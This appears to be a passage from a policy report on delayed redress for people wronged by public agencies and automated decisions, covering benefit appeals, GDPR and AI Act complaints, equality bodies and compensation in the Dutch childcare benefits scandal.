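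Agencies that pay benefits can also point to real fraud. Michigan paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the pandemic, and Bridge Michigan reports that an audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. This is a good reason to check claims before paying them, but a weaker reason to collect an alleged debt before deciding the appeal against it.

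### What waiting costs a poor person

In Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a group action in Michigan, workers said that the state agency had ordered them to repay pandemic benefits before it resolved their appeals. A court gave preliminary approval to a $55 million settlement in April 2024, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2024). The agency did not admit wrongdoing but agreed not to resume collection until a court allowed it. The class includes people whose appeals the agency had never processed or had later deleted, according to ClaimDepot's *State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency $55M Settlement for Improper Collection Claims*. These people may wait for months without knowing that nobody is considering their appeals.

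Most people with a benefit dispute never reach a court like this and depend on a tribunal. In Britain, an appeal to the benefits tribunal takes roughly half a year, after an internal review that takes weeks or months. Employment cases in busy regions can wait well over a year for a full hearing. These waits are much shorter than Idaho's, but the claimant usually has no court order to keep payments coming.

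Suppose the department wrongly stops a payment of £400 a month and a tribunal restores it after seven months, with £2,800 in arrears. A claimant who can live on savings ends up almost where they started, but one who has to borrow £400 at the start of each month at 3% a month owes about £3,157 by the end, £357 more than the arrears. Benefit arrears usually include nothing for the cost of borrowing. Someone who cannot borrow falls behind with the rent, and if they are evicted, the arrears will not reverse it.

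Waiting also weakens a person's case. Payslips go missing, witnesses move and employers close. People who are evicted may lose their paperwork and may not get the letter with their hearing date. In Michigan, people had to return their claim forms eight to ten years after the accusation, and those who had lost their homes because of it must have been among the hardest to reach by post. An agency's records are usually safer, though the agency may delete them.

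Some people give up, though nobody can say how many. Counts of withdrawn appeals include people who withdrew after the agency conceded as well as people who couldn't face a hearing. Claimants who are short of money also have a reason to accept a poor offer. Someone owed £2,800 who is about to lose their flat may sensibly take £1,000 today, and the case will be recorded as an agreed settlement.

Others die before they get an answer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people who had appealed against a refusal of disability benefits died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision. They were just over 1% of those who appealed. About 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy while waiting between 2014 and 2019. The median wait peaked at 839 days, for appeals lodged in 2015. The refusals were mostly ordinary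 decisions by officials. Many of the people who died were already very ill, so the figures do not show that waiting killed them.

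## Is a complaint to a regulator a cheaper and faster route?

Complaining to a data protection authority is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so it costs far less than going to court, but it is often no quicker. The authority usually can't award damages, so people have to claim those in court.

The route worked well in one Austrian case. In August 2024 noyb, a Vienna campaign group that brings privacy cases for individuals, complained on behalf of someone whom an energy supplier had turned down. A credit agency, KSV1870, had scored the person automatically and the supplier had then refused the contract automatically, and neither company had told the customer. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Austrian authority decided the case within sixteen months. It ordered KSV1870 to explain the score and to stop running automated credit checks on the complainant without consent.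 Mary Louis needed a federal lawsuit to challenge a similar refusal. The Austrian ban covers only the complainant's data, however, and brought them no money.

### From complaint to decision

People can complain to the authority in the country where they live, where they work or where the breach happened. Officials first check that the complaint is admissible, which means it must concern the complainant's own data, and someone who wants to see, correct or delete data must already have asked the organisation. The Irish authority supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It logged 16,160 new cases in 2025, but only 3,385 went on to its complaint-handling process, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The rest included requests for advice and problems that data protection law does not cover.

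Officials then ask the organisation for its side. In 2025 the Irish authority's staff visited 13 organisations that had ignored the authority or the complainant, including restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office. Many complaints end at this stage because the organisation concedes. Otherwise the authority can reject the complaint, give advice, order the organisation to comply, or issue a reprimand, which is a formal finding that the organisation broke the law. The Irish authority reprimanded the Irish Prison Service for using security camera footage in a disciplinary case against an employee. Authorities can also impose fines, but the money goes to the state.

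If the organisation has its main European office in another country, the local authority passes the complaint to the authority there, known as the lead authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, complained in Norway in March 2025, and the Norwegian authority forwarded the case to Ireland. The lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings all the authorities together, settles the dispute.

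These steps can take years. noyb complained about Facebook on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. The Irish authority circulated a draft decision in 2021, and in December 2022 the Board told it to investigate Facebook's use of sensitive data as well. The Irish authority sued the Board over this instruction and lost in January 2025, so part of the complaint still needed investigating nearly seven years after noyb filed it.

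A complainant can appeal against an authority's decision in a national court, or sue an authority that has not made one. Either step brings back the costs that the complaint avoided. In August 2021 noyb filed complaints about two German news sites that made readers pay or accept tracking. Almost four years later neither responsible authority had ruled on the complaints, though one had written a 12-page decision explaining why it could not yet do so. The complainant sued both authorities.

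### What an authority can put right

A regulator is most useful to someone whose file contains a clear factual error. According to the Data Protection Commission, the right to correction covers facts that can be proved true or false, but usually not opinions, unless the facts behind them are wrong. A complaint should help the borrower in the earlier example, whose score of 0.73 was based partly on someone else's missed payments. It would help much less if the data were right and the borrower thought the formula was unfair.

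A complaint can also get people evidence. In 2025, 42% of GDPR complaints in Ireland were about requests for personal data that had gone unanswered or been answered only in part. The Irish authority says most of these complaints arise from another dispute, such as a conflict with an employer or a disagreement over money. Requesting the data is often the cheapest way to prepare such a case, so these complaints don't necessarily show that people misunderstand the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the right of access to requests made for "data protection purposes". noyb warns that an employer could then refuse to give a record of hours to an employee claiming unpaid wages.

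Some companies ignore regulators. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, a total of roughly €100 million. The company did not challenge those decisions, but the authorities have found no way to enforce them. Decisions against a local landlord or employer are easier to enforce.

### How long complainants wait

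Most ordinary complaints in Ireland are eventually closed. TheStory.ie's *Data Protection Commission says 111 complaints that are at least five years* (2026) reports, using figures released under freedom of information law, that the regulator had received almost 30,000 complaints since May 2018 and that about 3,900 were still open. Only 616 of the open complaints dated from before 2024, under 3% of those received in that period. The regulator said most of these were waiting for it to finish an inquiry, for a related court case, or for staff to work through complex issues. The other open complaints were about half of those received in 2024 and 2025.

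The backlog of complaints is growing. The Irish authority took on 3,385 complaints in 2025 and concluded 2,569, but 1,691 of those had arrived in earlier years, so it concluded only about a quarter of the new complaints that year. France's authority, the CNIL, received 20,150 complaints and dealt with 18,123 (CNIL (2026)).

noyb's cases take longer. Its *DSB (Austria)* tracker showed, in early 2025, an average of just over two years for closed Austrian cases and almost two years and ten months for those still pending. Other countries' authorities were handling many of them. noyb deliberately targets large companies and disputed points of law, so these averages say little about a complaint against a local employer. But simple complaints against large companies can be slow too. YouTube gave one user only part of the data it held, and noyb complained in January 2019. The Austrian authority ordered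 YouTube to comply in August 2025.

A court would not necessarily have been faster. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, sued Facebook's parent company in 2014 to see all of his data, and won in Austria's Supreme Court in December 2025.

### How often a complaint ends in a sanction

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that 1.3% of cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. The share ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, with Ireland at 0.26% and France at 0.10%. noyb counted both complaints and investigations that the authorities started themselves, and treated every result other than a fine as the same.

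In France, the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists 83 sanctions for 2025, 78 of them fines, and 143 orders to comply. Including reminders and warnings, the CNIL made 259 formal decisions that year. That is one sanction for every 218 complaints it dealt with (about 0.5%) and one formal decision for every 70 (about 1.4%). These rates don't measure a complainant's chance of success, because some decisions follow the CNIL's own inspections, one decision can answer many complaints, and an organisation may correct its mistake before any decision.

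noyb's measure misses much of what individuals want. Its own victory over KSV1870 produced orders and, as far as noyb reports, no fine, so it would count among the 98.7%. The group also points out that Spanish police issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022, when the country's data protection authority issued 378 fines. But a speed camera detects and proves the offence at once, whereas somebody has to investigate a data complaint. noyb has a better argument about deterrence. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would make its managers take compliance more seriously.

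Complaint totals are also hard to compare because some sources count all cases as complaints. The foreword to the Irish report gives a 45% rise in complaints, but that is the rise in all new cases, and complaints rose by 27%. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reports that the authority is heading for 20,000 complaints in 2026, but this figure also covers all cases. TheStory.ie gives 3,681 complaints for 2025, almost 300 more than the annual report, perhaps because officials classified some cases at different times.

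The authority links part of the rise to people using AI to write their complaints. AI saves complainants time and helps those who find forms hard, but officials say it also produces longer files and sometimes invalid requests. This can lengthen the wait for everyone who complains.

### Staff shortages and trivial complaints

The fullest account of the authorities' own difficulties is *GDPR in practice* (2024), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). Between June 2022 and June 2023, the agency held 70 interviews with staff of the authorities in all 27 member states. At most authorities, the agency spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions.

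A large majority of interviewees said that a lack of money and staff was a major obstacle to doing everything the GDPR requires. Budgets had grown when the law took effect, but so had the work. The GDPR obliges authorities to handle every complaint, and many authorities put complaints ahead of advising governments, informing the public or starting their own investigations. Some had no capacity to start investigations at all. They also found it hard to compete with private companies for technical specialists.

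In an earlier survey by the agency, 69% of people in the EU had heard of the GDPR. Officials still received many trivial or unfounded complaints, which the agency takes as a sign that people know the law's name better than its content. Most authorities wanted to explain the law to the public but found this hard with their resources.

The interviewees had an interest in larger budgets, and the agency did not compare their accounts with spending or case figures. noyb doubts that money is the main problem, because the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. But fines are a poor measure of an authority's work, and Austria's staff shortage is easy to document. According to E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025*, the Austrian authority had 58 staff at the end of 2025 and expected its budget to fall from €6.1 million to €5.9 million in 2026.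 It described delays as unavoidable.

### The new deadlines

The EU has responded with a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border complaints, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It came into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only complaints lodged after 2 April 2027. The table lists its main deadlines and the GDPR's existing period for objections.

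| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Local authority rejects a complaint that lacks required information | 2 weeks |
| Local authority sends the complaint to the lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority accepts the case or refers a dispute over who is responsible | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities | 15 months, or 12 in simple cases |
| Other authorities object | 4 weeks |
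| Lead authority adopts the decision if nobody objects | 1 month |

An undisputed case on the 15-month track should therefore take up to about 20 months. The lead authority can add up to 12 months for a complex case, bringing the total to about 32. The ordinary limit is somewhat shorter than noyb's average for closed Austrian cases, and the extended limit is longer. An authority that misses a deadline can still issue a valid decision, but a court must take the delay into account when a complainant sues over inaction.

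Complainants gain more from the other provisions. They need to supply only their contact details, a description of the breach and enough information to identify the organisation, although national rules on matters such as language still apply. They need to deal only with the authority they first approached. Before rejecting a complaint, the lead authority must give its reasons and allow at least three weeks for a reply. If it intends to find a breach, the complainant may read and comment on its preliminary findings, with trade secrets removed. Every complaint must end in a decision that the complainant can challenge in court.

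An authority can also close a complaint early if it concerns a right such as access and the authority has evidence that the organisation has put the matter right. The complainant then has four weeks to object, and loses that chance if they miss the letter or do not understand it.

The campaign network EDRi welcomes the deadlines and the duty to decide, but its *A missed opportunity for enforcement* argues that lead authorities keep too much discretion. noyb thinks the procedure may become more complicated. The bigger limitation for the people in this report is that the regulation does not cover purely domestic complaints, as Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* notes. The deadlines will usually not apply when someone complains about the benefits office, a local landlord or an employer in their own country. Complaints about police investigations come under a separate EU law,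 so the deadlines will not apply to a person whom software wrongly matched to a suspect either.

### Should authorities choose a few large inquiries?

The Irish authority says it directs its resources where they bring "the greatest benefit to the maximum number of people". The GDPR makes this easier by requiring authorities to investigate complaints only "to the extent appropriate". The Austrian authority instead puts complaints first, because each person has a right to have theirs handled, and investigates on its own initiative only if it has a concrete suspicion of a serious breach.

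Suppose a complaint takes 20 hours of staff time and a large inquiry takes 10,000. The inquiry then displaces 500 complaints, so it is worthwhile if it corrects similar harm for more than 500 people. An inquiry into Robodebt's averaging rule would easily have met this threshold. It would also have reached people who never knew their debts were wrong, whereas an authority that only answers complaints mainly helps people who know how to complain. An authority can also demand an organisation's records of all its decisions, which is often the only way to find a pattern.

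The calculation assumes that large inquiries correct decisions about individuals, and many do not. The Irish authority imposed €530.8 million in fines in 2025, of which €530 million came from one inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China. No user received any of it. A less costly inquiry examined face matching for Ireland's Public Services Card. It is more directly relevant to vulnerable people because many welfare payments require the card.

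People can also lose their status as complainants while a regulator investigates. A Lithuanian company, Whitebridge AI, sells reports on people compiled from their social media. When noyb complained on behalf of people who wanted to see and correct their reports, the Lithuanian authority opened its own investigation and, as national law requires, stopped examining the complaint. It promised to tell noyb the result. Under the new regulation, people can still count as complainants when an investigation is already running, but this will help only in later cross-border cases.

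There is a strong case for a large inquiry when a faulty rule affects thousands of people in the same way, but a general inquiry will not find an individual's file that contains another person's debts. An authority could group complaints about the same system into one inquiry and still decide quickly whether an organisation must hand over or correct a person's data. FRA's interviewees described grouping complaints, sending standard replies and using automation, but the authorities had no common rules for these methods.

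### Complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act leaves the authorities even more freedom. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe and lawful. The complainant does not need to have been harmed or to have a personal interest, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. A charity could therefore report a recruitment tool without first finding an applicant the tool had rejected, which avoids the problem that some people never learn that software scored them.

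But the authority only has to take the complaint "into account" in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The Act does not require it to decide the complaint, and the complainant has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to go to court when an authority fails to respond. The authority may use the complaint to choose which systems to inspect, then order a company to fix its software without reviewing any individual rejection. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left the wording on complaints unchanged, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The lawmakers assumed that people could get redress elsewhere, since the European Commission's *Recital 170* says that EU and national law already provide effective remedies.

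Some complainants may not yet know where to write, because some entries in the European Commission's list of national contact points, *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*, still await a final national decision. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so until then the Act offers little basis for a complaint about a credit score or a recruitment tool.

### Equality bodies

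Someone who suspects discrimination can also go to an equality body, a public organisation that helps victims free of charge. Two 2024 EU directives (2024/1499 and 2024/1500) set minimum standards for these bodies. Governments had until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law. The bodies must be independent, have enough resources and be able to inquire into suspected discrimination. They must also have some right to act in court, but governments can choose whether this means suing on a victim's behalf, supporting a victim's own case or suing in the body's own name. In some countries, the victim may therefore still have to bring the lawsuit.

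A few equality bodies took on algorithm cases before the deadline. In Finland, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman brought a case against a lender that had refused a man credit based on statistics about his sex, age, native language and place of residence, without looking at his own payment record. In 2018 a tribunal banned the practice, with a penalty of €100,000 if the lender continued. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex.

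The Dutch institute also heard a complaint from Robin Pocornie, a Black student who said exam software had failed to detect her face. EU equality law requires the other side to disprove discrimination once a person has shown facts that suggest it. The institute held in December 2022 that Pocornie had shown such facts, and in October 2023 that her university had produced enough evidence to disprove discrimination. Although she lost, the university had to respond with evidence without her first having to examine how the software worked.

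These cases are few, and six months is too short to tell whether the directives will add many more. Equality bodies also cannot help everyone who receives a wrong decision, because an error is not necessarily discrimination. For example, a claimant's benefit may stop because software confused two people's wages.

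## Why are parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal still waiting for redress?

For more than a decade the Dutch tax administration ordered parents to repay childcare allowances that many of them had been entitled to, and treated thousands as fraudsters. The affair brought down the government in January 2021, and ministers promised generous compensation. Almost six years later, about 16,000 parents are still waiting for a decision on the damage they suffered, according to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). The Raad van State (Council of State), the country's highest administrative court, upheld the demands for repayment until 2019.

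### How the agency chose whom to check

The allowance covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The benefits branch of the tax administration, now called the Dienst Toeslagen, pays it in advance based on expected income and hours, then settles the difference once it knows the real figures. Parents with irregular work therefore often owe money back even when nobody has made a mistake.

From 2013 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials saw the score but not the reasons for it. Until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the agency did not need the information to decide who was entitled to the benefit. In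 December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, none of which went to parents.

Officials also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. After a tip about at most 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they pulled the records of about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. When fraud teams suspected a childminding agency, they treated all its customers as suspects. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the tax administration stopped the allowances of some 300 families in 2014 because they used the same agency in Eindhoven. Many of these families had a migrant background.

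Parents had no way of knowing this. Even with full access to the evidence, they would have found it hard to prove that nationality had made the difference to their score, because the model weighed many indicators together.

Software flagged the parents, but officials' later choices did more harm than the flag itself. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs of biased treatment that the finance ministry now looks for: the agency stopped the allowance without looking at the individual case, asked for far too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, did not ask again when a document was missing, or cut the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

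### How a €300 gap became a €10,000 debt

Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves and be able to prove it. If they could not prove they had paid the full share, the agency set their allowance for the whole year at zero.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parent pays €2,000. The parent can prove payments of only €11,700, perhaps because the childminder waived the last €300. Under the old rule, the agency would have demanded the full €10,000 back. If it had reduced the allowance in proportion, as it has in principle been required to do since October 2019, the allowance would have fallen to €9,750 and the parent would have owed €250. The old rule made the debt 40 times larger. The rule hit poor parents hardest, because the allowance covers most of the bill for people on low incomes and the money had already gone to the childminder.

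Some parents could not repay in affordable instalments because the agency had labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*, or O/GS). This label could block a personal payment plan or a debt settlement, according to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026). The agency also deducted debts from parents' other benefits. One mother in The Hague faced repayment demands for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the agency deducted part of the debt from her housing, health and child benefits, and that the court that later heard her children's case described a snowball effect.

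### The missing files

To contest a demand, parents needed to know what the agency thought they had done. In the CAF 11 case, the tax administration did not give parents or judges all the relevant documents. The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that it had left objections unanswered far beyond the legal time limits. In March 2017 one of the agency's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo came to light only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress.

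Parents' access to their files improved slowly after the scandal broke. In *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026), the record of a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the MP Jimmy Dijk recalled that on 11 November 2019 the then state secretary, Menno Snel, promised a group of parents their files within a month. Some of the files that arrived that December had page after page blacked out, and Snel resigned the same month. The 2026 debate was about parents still not getting their files.

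In July 2026 the broadcaster BNNVARA reported that the tax administration had deliberately made 64 million documents impossible to find. Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel's *Leermonitor* (2026), a monthly bulletin from a foundation that helps parents claim, lists the report in its press review. The total does not show how many of the documents belonged in parents' files, but it gives parents little reason to believe the tax administration when it says it has found nothing.

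The Council of State ruled on that problem on 25 November 2026. A woman had applied for the payment owed to parents wrongly given the O/GS label. The agency refused because it had found no trace of the label in its systems, and she objected that she could not check this. The judges asked staff to demonstrate at the hearing how they search. Their method had changed over the years, most recently in March 2026, so an older search might have missed something.

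The judges decided that the agency need not hand over the whole debt-collection file, but that what it must provide depends on what the file contains:

- If it refused a payment plan for some other reason, it must provide the documents that show this.
- If it applied only a standard payment plan, it must provide the documents about that plan.
- If it finds nothing, it must explain how it searched and in which systems, and respond to what the parent says.

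The agency has ten weeks to make a new decision, after which the court will give its final ruling. The last of these rules is the most useful to parents, because an answer of "we found nothing" used to end the matter. But it does not let parents see the systems, and it helps only those who have already applied and been refused.

### Why the courts agreed with the agency

A parent could object to the agency, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State. Parents with low incomes could apply for ordinary legal aid, which has an income test and usually requires a contribution. The families in the CAF 11 case had unusual help. Eva González Pérez, the lawyer who fought for many of them, was married to the owner of the childminding agency, so she saw the same accusation in many files, where a lawyer with one such client would have seen only a parent who could not find a receipt.

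Going to court rarely helped parents. For years the Council of State held that the law required the agency to reclaim the whole allowance when a parent could not prove all the costs, even if the result was unreasonable. District judges mostly followed this interpretation because the Council would probably have overturned them otherwise. On 23 October 2019 the Council ruled that the agency could weigh the consequences and reclaim less, although Parliament had not changed the wording of the law.

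Both levels of court have since examined their own conduct. A working group of district judges reported in October 2021 that, with few exceptions, the courts had not given parents the protection they needed and had put consistency with the higher court first. In November 2021, the Council of State's review concluded that the court had held on to the strict line for too long and could have changed it earlier. The court's chairman apologised to the parents.

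A parliamentary committee had already blamed the judges in December 2020, along with ministers, officials and parliament, which had passed the law. A strict rule is easier to defend when each judge sees one family at a time. The 2021 reviews suggest that more lawyers would not have been enough in these years, because the obstacle was a rule that the highest court had approved. Better representation might have alerted judges to the harm sooner, but that is a guess.

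### What recognised parents receive

Parents had until the end of 2023 to come forward, and roughly 70,000 did. The agency recognises a parent as a victim if it acted with bias, if the strict rules hit them unreasonably hard, or if it wrongly applied the O/GS label. The more than 40,000 recognised parents each receive at least €30,000. The state also cancels their public debts, takes over many private ones, and pays their children a smaller amount. For many people this settles the matter. The agency finished nearly all its full assessments around the end of 2025.

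The parents still waiting say their losses were greater than that, for instance because they lost a house, a business or their health. By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 had applied for further compensation, and the Ministerie van Financiën expected the total to reach about 26,000. A committee of experts, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade, used to assess each claim individually. At its pace, clearing the queue would have taken at least another ten to twenty years.

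In January 2025 a commission led by Chris van Dam advised the government to offer parents two faster routes to compensation, both using the same generous scale of fixed amounts (Tweede Kamer, 2026). One is the Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation started by Princess Laurentien that matches each parent with a volunteer who listens to their story and writes it down. The other is MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), which the government opened in December 2025. There are now four routes, because the old committee still has cases and the government has added an individual calculation for complicated losses.

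| Route | How it sets the amount | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SGH | Volunteer writes up the parent's story, analyst applies the fixed scale | 2,880 parents finished, 6,181 in progress (31 July) |
| MijnHerstel | Fixed scale | About 2,300 registered, 75 settlements signed (early July) |
| Commissie Werkelijke Schade | Individual assessment | Government is moving its queue to the first two routes |
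| Individual calculation | Parent shows the cause and the amount of each loss | Open since late September |

Most parents who have chosen a route prefer the foundation. In early July it was handling about 7,250 requests, roughly three-quarters of the total for the two main routes. This share should fall, because since 1 September the government has been sending parents to MijnHerstel if they did not choose.

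The individual calculation again requires parents to make plausible both the amount of their losses and that the allowance debt caused them, sometimes for events fifteen years ago. The fixed scale doesn't require them to prove that the debt caused each loss. The Ministerie van Financiën intends the individual calculation for parents whose losses exceed what the whole fixed scale can cover, and they can also choose it after going through SGH or MijnHerstel. The ministry sensibly offers an information meeting beforehand, but a parent who turns it down gets only a letter.

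Parents can prove that the scandal caused their harm, but it can take years. Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A court ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards them, and they have been fighting over the actual damage ever since. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reported in September that an independent examination had linked the psychological harm to them and their children to the scandal. Their lawyer said no civil case had established such a link before.

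Parents who emigrated face additional trouble. The ministry supports about 1,700 such parents in 45 countries, half of them in Belgium. Dutch law cannot make foreign creditors pause debt collection, although the Belgian government has agreed to cooperate. In some countries the compensation may count as income or wealth, and parents may lose local benefits as a result. The state secretary considers it unrealistic to negotiate exemptions with all these governments.

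### Three hundred cases a month

The government wants to finish compensating everyone financially by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the foundation was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Closing 675 a month for the remaining 15 months would complete about 10,000 cases, so the ministry must expect several thousand more parents to join those already in the process. At 300 a month, 10,000 cases would take until the middle of 2029.

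More volunteers might not help much. By the end of July the foundation had certified 7,589, more than the number of parents it was dealing with, and only 401 parents were waiting for a match. The largest group, 2,016, were still working on their written account, 1,729 had only registered or attended a first meeting, and 794 were at the stage where analysts calculate the damage. A volunteer gives about 15 hours, but the parent has to relive and document up to eighteen years. Dirk Kiers, a member of the foundation's board, blames part of the foundation's higher-than-expected cost on the ministry, which asks for a lot of documentary evidence of the damage.

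Parents seem to value this slow method. Of those who completed it, 2,880 signed a settlement and 55 refused. Another 275 had dropped out. The figures don't show whether those who signed were satisfied with the amount or just tired.

### Deadlines that nobody can enforce

Under Dutch law, people can normally ask a court to set a new deadline when an agency misses one, with a penalty for each day of delay. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State set this penalty at zero for a year in the parents' cases, because the agency could not decide any faster and the payments no longer put useful pressure on it. The state secretary told parliament that the system had been unable to cope with so many cases and had therefore not complied with the law.

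Two lower courts disagreed and kept imposing penalties, the district court for the central Netherlands (Midden-Nederland) in July and the one in Gelderland in August, as Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported. On 2 December the Council of State confirmed its position. The agency could not say, when asked, how long a claim usually takes, so the Council applied the statutory two-week deadline, which it admitted was unrealistic, with no penalty until 3 June 2027. A judge can set a different deadline if the agency can say when it will decide a particular claim.

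The agency still has to pay if it is late in deciding an objection to an earlier decision on damage. In these cases it gets an extra 60 weeks, then owes €100 a day, up to €15,000. So a parent who disputes a decision now has more power to hurry the agency than a parent still waiting for a first one.

The Raad van State acknowledged that its ruling is in tension with parents' right to effective legal protection, and wrote that the situation had only losers. It also called penalties counterproductive, which is plausible because other parents wait longer when the agency handles those with court orders first. But without penalties, a parent can win a ruling that the agency is late and gain nothing from it, which in Stewart's terms is a standard without a remedy.

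### Free lawyers, with exceptions

Since March 2021, recognised parents have had their own legal aid scheme, with no income test and no contribution. It is more generous than anything available to the British parents and tenants described earlier, but it covers only disputes about compensation. Municipalities must also help victims rebuild their lives, for example with housing, work or health, and the scheme does not cover disputes with municipalities about this help.

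In September 2026 the newspaper Trouw reported that parents would have to pay for their own lawyer in disputes with their municipality, and that the legal aid scheme had also become less generous in some other procedures (Binnenlands Bestuur, *Toeslagenouder die bij gemeente aanklopt moet advocaat zelf betalen*, 2026). Answering an MP's questions on 9 September, Palmen-Schlangen denied that anything had been taken away, saying the scheme had never covered municipal support (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Moinat (Groep Markuszower)*, 2026).

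In November 2024 a district court ruled that the scheme left room for such disputes. The body that runs legal aid appealed after consulting Palmen and the justice ministry. On 1 May 2026, before the appeal was decided, the government rewrote the text to exclude these cases expressly. On 1 July the Council of State ruled that the old text had excluded them too. Palmen is therefore right about the law, but in practice parents permanently lost an option that one court had recognised.

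Parents can still apply for ordinary legal aid, as anyone in a dispute with a municipality can, so it is an exaggeration to say that the poorest must "pay for it themselves". Parents whose income is too high to qualify will have to pay the whole bill.

The same revision widened the scheme in other ways. It now pays for experts and for mediation that fails during an appeal, covers the relatives of parents who have died, and supports people who applied after the 2023 deadline. It also covers help with MijnHerstel and the individual calculation, where parents who must prove causation need it most. The lawyers' working group had asked for more hours for appeals and complex claims. The ministry refused because a study of lawyers' time sheets had not shown that they regularly exceed the hours paid for. It promised another study at the end of 2026, and back pay if that study shows that they do.

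### Did 20,000 parents receive money by mistake?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, which would come to €600 million at the minimum of €30,000 each. The claim concerns parents who said that the tax administration had stopped their allowance without asking them anything. For a long time the agency could not prove that it had written to them, so it accepted their account. Records that have since turned up show which letters it sent.

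The state secretary called the article inaccurate and incomplete. She wrote that the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. A parent may also count as a victim for several reasons, and the agency never recorded missing replies as a separate reason. Only a full reassessment of every parent could produce a number. She refuses to do this, and nobody will have to repay anything. The government promised at the start not to reopen any parent's recognition as a victim, and she says a reassessment would frighten parents and delay the rest.

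This reply gives good reason to doubt NRC's exact figure, but less reason to think the problem is small. A record that the agency did ask is relevant evidence against a complaint that it never asked, even if there may be other grounds for complaint. The Ministerie van Financiën itself uses the records when parents object, appeal or sue.

On 24 June 2026, the district court for the central Netherlands decided one such lawsuit, which the children of a recognised mother had brought against the state. After looking at the letters, the court concluded that "with today's knowledge" the family had not been a victim of bias, although its members had received almost €700,000, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026). The agency had recognised the mother on the basis of her own account, according to *Vragen van het lid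 Ceulemans (JA21) aan de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

It was defensible to believe parents when the state had lost track of its own letters. Otherwise, parents would have had to prove that a letter had never arrived, which is nearly impossible, and the state would have repeated the agency's original mistake of treating missing paperwork as evidence of guilt. A wrong refusal would also have harmed a real victim far more than a wrong payment harmed the treasury.

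Redress as a whole is still slow despite the generous first step. Some parents whom the agency wrongly recognised as victims have probably also claimed further damage, which would put them in the same queue as people who lost their homes. The ministry has also moved the checking to the second stage, where it now asks for evidence that it did not require at the first. It consults the letters only when somebody objects or sues, so parents who challenge a decision face a test that others don't. They don't risk having to repay, but a judge could find in public that they were never victims.

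The agency could have reduced the conflict between speed and accuracy by finding its records before it began paying compensation. Using only its payment data, it could have made a fixed payment to everyone who had repaid a whole year's allowance, then individually assessed only the claims for more than that amount.

### The children's claims

Children of victims grew up with debt collectors at the door, and some were taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (September 2026) reported that the government would not have all these removal files reassessed for now, although it had promised to. How often the allowance debts caused a removal is disputed, and without a reassessment most families will not find out whether the debts caused theirs.

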